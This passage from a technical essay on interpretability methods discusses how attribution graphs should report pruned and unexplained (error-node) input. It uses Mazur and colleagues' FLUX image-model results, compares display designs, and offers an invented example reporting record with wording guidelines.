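Mazur and colleagues give the most detailed example of reporting the hidden part. They mainly study FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text prompts. The layers they examine process text and image in separate streams. Each graph explains the input to one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one step of generating the image.

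As in other attribution graphs, the contributions to the target feature plus a constant add up exactly to its input before pruning. The researchers use this to measure how far the sum differs from the true value as the graph shrinks.

Each stream is pruned separately, at the usual thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for arrows. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and arrows by about 10. The average graph for image features, for example, shrinks from 888 to 337 nodes and from about 274,000 to 21,000 arrows.

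The average gap between the sum and the true input widens from 7.9 to 12.4 per cent for image features and from 5.1 to 9.1 per cent for text features. This increase of about 4 percentage points isn't comparable with the 20 per cent loss of completeness that Ameisen and colleagues report, because the gap counts only contributions that are missing from the graph. Error nodes are still in it, so a graph made up entirely of error nodes could have a gap of zero.

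The gap can even shrink when pruning removes more, if the lost contributions happen to offset an earlier loss. Mazur and colleagues call such improvements an artefact of the measure. Their breakdown of the target's input, averaged over the graphs in each group, is more informative:

| Source of the target feature's input | Text features (35 graphs) | Image features (51 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the pruned graph | 84.1% | 46.1% |
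| The model's own inputs | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Small contributions dropped while building the graph | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Pruning removes about the same share of the input in both groups, but the share from error nodes is almost nine times as large for image features. Neither a single figure for "missing" input nor the size of the graph would show this difference. Mazur and colleagues advise readers to treat a graph for an image feature as an account of roughly half of the input, and figure captions need plain statements of this kind.

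The table has three limits that matter to anyone copying it. The first is that it covers only the arrows that go directly into the target. The comparable figure in the toy graph is 85 per cent, the share of L's input that comes from features, but only 73 per cent of the influence on L starts at the prompt. Features can supply most of a target's input and still depend heavily on error nodes.

The shares also keep their signs, so opposite effects cancel. Separate positive and negative totals would avoid this.

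Finally, the row for error nodes combines truncation error with reconstruction error, which is what the transcoder missed. The software traces at most 1,000 features per graph and adds the contributions of any others it has found to a "truncation error" node. Mazur and colleagues point out that large truncation errors call for a higher limit, while large reconstruction errors call for a better transcoder. Their table doesn't separate the two, so a reader can't tell which change would do more to reduce the 30.1 per cent. Circuit-tracer's cap on feature nodes could create a similar ambiguity, so a viewer should report features beyond the cap separately from reconstruction error.

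#### Keeping every error node without filling the screen

Mazur and colleagues can keep every error node because they merge nodes across text and image positions. A graph for a feature in layer 12 then has at most 48 error nodes, one for reconstruction and one for truncation in each of the two streams at each of the 12 earlier layers.

Graphs of language models usually keep tokens separate, so with the 17-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the graph for a ten-token prompt can have 170 error nodes. Merging them by layer would leave 17, and merging them by token would leave ten. Neither merge can create a loop in the graph, because error nodes have no incoming arrows.

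Merging by token is probably better for most prompts. In the malware graph, the most useful clue was that the errors were on the scrambled words, and merging by layer would have erased it. A viewer could let the reader open a merged node to see which layers contributed most.

### Four displays of the same graph

Several designs could show the hidden part of a graph, and the toy graph is small enough to compare them on. The table shows the toy graph at a node threshold of 0.8, which removes feature F3 and error nodes R1 and R2.

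| Design | What the reader would see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden inputs at each node | L: 75% visible, 10% pruned, 15% error. F1: 76% visible, 24% error. F2: 100% visible | No view of where the pruned influence came from |
| Faded nodes and arrows | F3, R1 and R2 in grey, including the second route from T2 to L | Clutter in a large graph |
| Threshold slider with a score | A replacement score of 0.63, out of a possible 0.73 | Usually lost in a figure |
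| Coverage line | 63% traced to the prompt, 10% pruned, 27% error | No sign of which nodes are affected |

#### Hidden inputs at each node

In this design, the software adds up the shares of each node's input before pruning. It must not rescale the visible inputs afterwards, or L would appear to get all of its input from F1 and F2.

The simplest version gives each node two extra inputs, one marked "removed" and one marked "error", but this would crowd a real graph. Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph has 55 nodes at the default threshold, so two extra boxes for each could bring it to 165, more than the 137 it has at a threshold of 0.9. A small divided bar inside each existing box would give the same information without adding nodes.

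The bars also show the combined share of many weak features, which the ranking scores one at a time. Clicking the pruned part of a bar could open a list of the removed features. In the toy graph, the list for L would contain F3 and show that all of F3's input comes from T2. For attention, Neuronpedia's format can already keep pruned nodes in a side list, so the viewer can label them in the connections panel without drawing them in the graph. The format could handle ordinary pruned features the same way.

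The bar should distinguish inputs that promote a node from those that suppress it, because suppression can change which experiment is worth running. Mazur and colleagues found a feature active on the word "dog" with negative arrows to features for cats. When they suppressed only the dog features, the dog disappeared from 29 of 36 images, but a cat appeared in only one. When they also inverted the suppressing feature, 36 per cent of the images had a cat instead of a dog. They caution that the two experiments used different strengths. Still, a researcher who saw only the supporting arrows would have had no reason to try the second experiment.

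#### Faded nodes and arrows

Fading works well in the toy graph, where a grey F3 shows the second route from T2. But in the acronym graph, loosening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 82 faded nodes to the 55 solid ones, and the faded nodes' arrows would cross the arrows the reader is trying to follow.

Makers of brain-imaging maps can likewise leave areas below a statistical threshold blank, or colour them faintly so that a near miss looks different from no effect. The comparison supports fading only up to a point, because arrows in a graph overlap, whereas each part of the brain has its own place on the map and a faint area doesn't cover a strong one. A pruning threshold also isn't a test of statistical significance, since a faded arrow has an exact weight and is faint only because that weight is small.

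Fading each arrow by its own weight would also make a group of weak features almost invisible, even when their combined contribution is large. It therefore makes sense to show faded arrows for the hidden inputs only when the reader selects a node, and to keep the bar that shows their total.

#### A slider tied to a score

A viewer could count removed nodes as error in a score displayed next to the filter control. A reader of the acronym graph could then decide whether the gain in completeness was worth 82 more nodes.

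The slider should show the maximum replacement score alongside the current one, as the toy graph illustrates. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 brings back R2 and then R1, but the score stays at 0.63 because both are error nodes, which don't count as explained influence. The score reaches its maximum of 0.73 only at a threshold of 1, when F3 returns. If the screen shows "0.63 of a possible 0.73", a reader can see that better pruning could recover 0.10 and that recovering the remaining 0.27 would require a better transcoder.

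The browser has no copy of the removed nodes, so circuit-tracer would have to calculate these scores at several thresholds beforehand and save a small table with the graph.

#### A coverage line in every figure

A slider is no help once someone has pasted a screenshot into a slide. A coverage line is more durable, provided the software draws it inside the image instead of leaving it to the caption. It needs only two replacement scores, one for the unpruned graph and one for the pruned graph with removed nodes counted as error:

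- traced to the prompt = score after pruning
- pruned = score before pruning − score after pruning
- error = 1 − score before pruning

A figure of hand-picked nodes needs one more category, for readable nodes that the researcher left out. For the toy graph, the line would change as follows:

| Figure | Traced through the nodes shown | Left out by the researcher | Pruned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
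| Unpruned graph | 73% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Pruned graph | 63% | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| Only T1, F1 and L | 38% | 25% | 10% | 27% |

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes describe such omissions in words. In their multiple-choice example, they say they left out a direct path from the token "B" and some paths through a feature for saying "B". This is good practice because it identifies what is missing, and adding a percentage would show how much the missing paths matter.

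Their objection to scoring hand-picked subgraphs also applies to the coverage line, so a low figure in the first column doesn't make a diagram bad. But if the line reports the researcher's omissions separately from pruning and error, readers can at least see that the omissions were deliberate, and the researcher can explain them in the text.

The coverage line and divided bars on the main path are the best combination for a published figure because both remain when the figure is copied. Faded arrows, lists of removed features and the slider belong in the interactive viewer.

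#### Testing the displays on readers

These recommendations are based mostly on the information each design makes available, which readers may still ignore. The evaluations by Ameisen and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues measure features, graphs and the effects of interventions. To find out whether a display changes people's conclusions, researchers have to test it on people.

A small experiment would be enough to start. Half of the participants would get ordinary pruned graphs, and the other half the same graphs with bars and a coverage line. Everyone would answer the same questions, such as how much of an output's input comes from the visible features and whether the graph shows what activated a given feature. Mazur and colleagues labelled their generated images in a similar way, with fixed answers and annotators who didn't know which intervention they were judging.

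The experiment should include some graphs with almost nothing hidden. If the bars make people doubt those graphs as well, the display is only making readers more suspicious. The experiment should also record how long people take, because the strongest argument for hiding parts of a graph is that it makes the graph easier to read.

### A filled-in reporting record

A paper can report the pruned influence and unexplained residual without new software. The record below is for the invented Dallas graph at a node threshold of 0.9, and the prompt details are also invented.

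| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A Texas feature contributes to "Austin" |
| Selection of prompts | 20 questions about state capitals, written before tracing. The model answered 16 correctly, and 11 of those graphs contained a feature for the state. The Dallas prompt was first on the list |
| Limits before pruning | One output; feature cap not reached |
| Thresholds | Node 0.9, edge 0.98 |
| Nodes kept | 4 of 9, plus the output |
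| Replacement score | 0.75 before pruning, 0.71 after |
| Completeness score | 0.90 before pruning, 0.88 after |
| Scoring method | Absolute weights; removed nodes count as error; nodes without inputs left out of completeness |
| Coverage | 71% traced to the prompt, 4% pruned, 25% error |
| Error share on the main path | "Austin" 5%, "say Austin" 5%, "Texas" 80% |
| Threshold sweep | "Texas" enters at 0.9, the error node behind it at 0.95 and the word "Dallas" at 0.99 |
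| Tests on the original model | None |

Pruning removed more than half of the nodes and 4 per cent of the influence. That 4 per cent is exactly the influence of the word "Dallas" through "Texas", which is where the chain should begin. The replacement score fell by only 0.04 and completeness by only 0.02, so the graph would look safe to publish from the scores alone, but the problem is visible in the error share and the sweep.

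A caption doesn't have room for the whole record. The most useful items to include are the thresholds, the coverage line and the worst-explained node on the main path. The rest can go in an appendix. The researcher should also publish the raw graph so that readers can recalculate everything in the record except the selection of prompts and the tests. Neuronpedia's format has optional fields for the software's name and version and for the transcoders' addresses, both of which a reader needs to trace the prompt again.

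Researchers need to give counts when they describe how they selected prompts. "We show a representative example" could mean that the mechanism appeared in 11 of 16 graphs or in one of 16. Mazur and colleagues describe their search more specifically. They inspected roughly 2,000 features and kept a graph when it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. Readers therefore know that the published graphs are selected examples.

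#### Wording for each level of coverage

The wording of a claim should follow the worst-explained step it includes. For the Dallas example, different results would permit different sentences:

| Result on the main path | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Little pruned or error input at any node | "The graph traces a route from 'Dallas' through 'Texas' to 'Austin'." |
| Pruned features supply much of the input to "Texas" | "'Dallas' feeds into 'Texas', along with many weaker features that the figure leaves out." |
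| Error nodes supply a third of the input to "Texas" | "'Dallas' supplies part of the input to 'Texas', but a third of that input is unexplained." |
| Error nodes supply more than half of the input to "Texas" | "A Texas feature contributes to 'Austin'. The graph doesn't establish what activated it." |
| No Texas feature appears | "No Texas feature passed the node threshold of 0.9." |

If pruned features supply much of the input, the researcher can usually improve on the second sentence by loosening the threshold and reading those features. A researcher who uses the last sentence should also report the error share at the position where they expected the feature, since an error node there may contain the missing feature.

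All five sentences describe the graph. However high the coverage is, researchers need an intervention to claim that the model "uses" or "relies on" the Texas feature, and they need the results for the other prompts to make a claim about state capitals in general.

The record for the invented graph leads to the fourth sentence, which would read, with its number included: "A Texas feature contributes to 'Austin', but 80 per cent of that feature's input comes from an error node, so the graph doesn't show that the model got Texas from Dallas."
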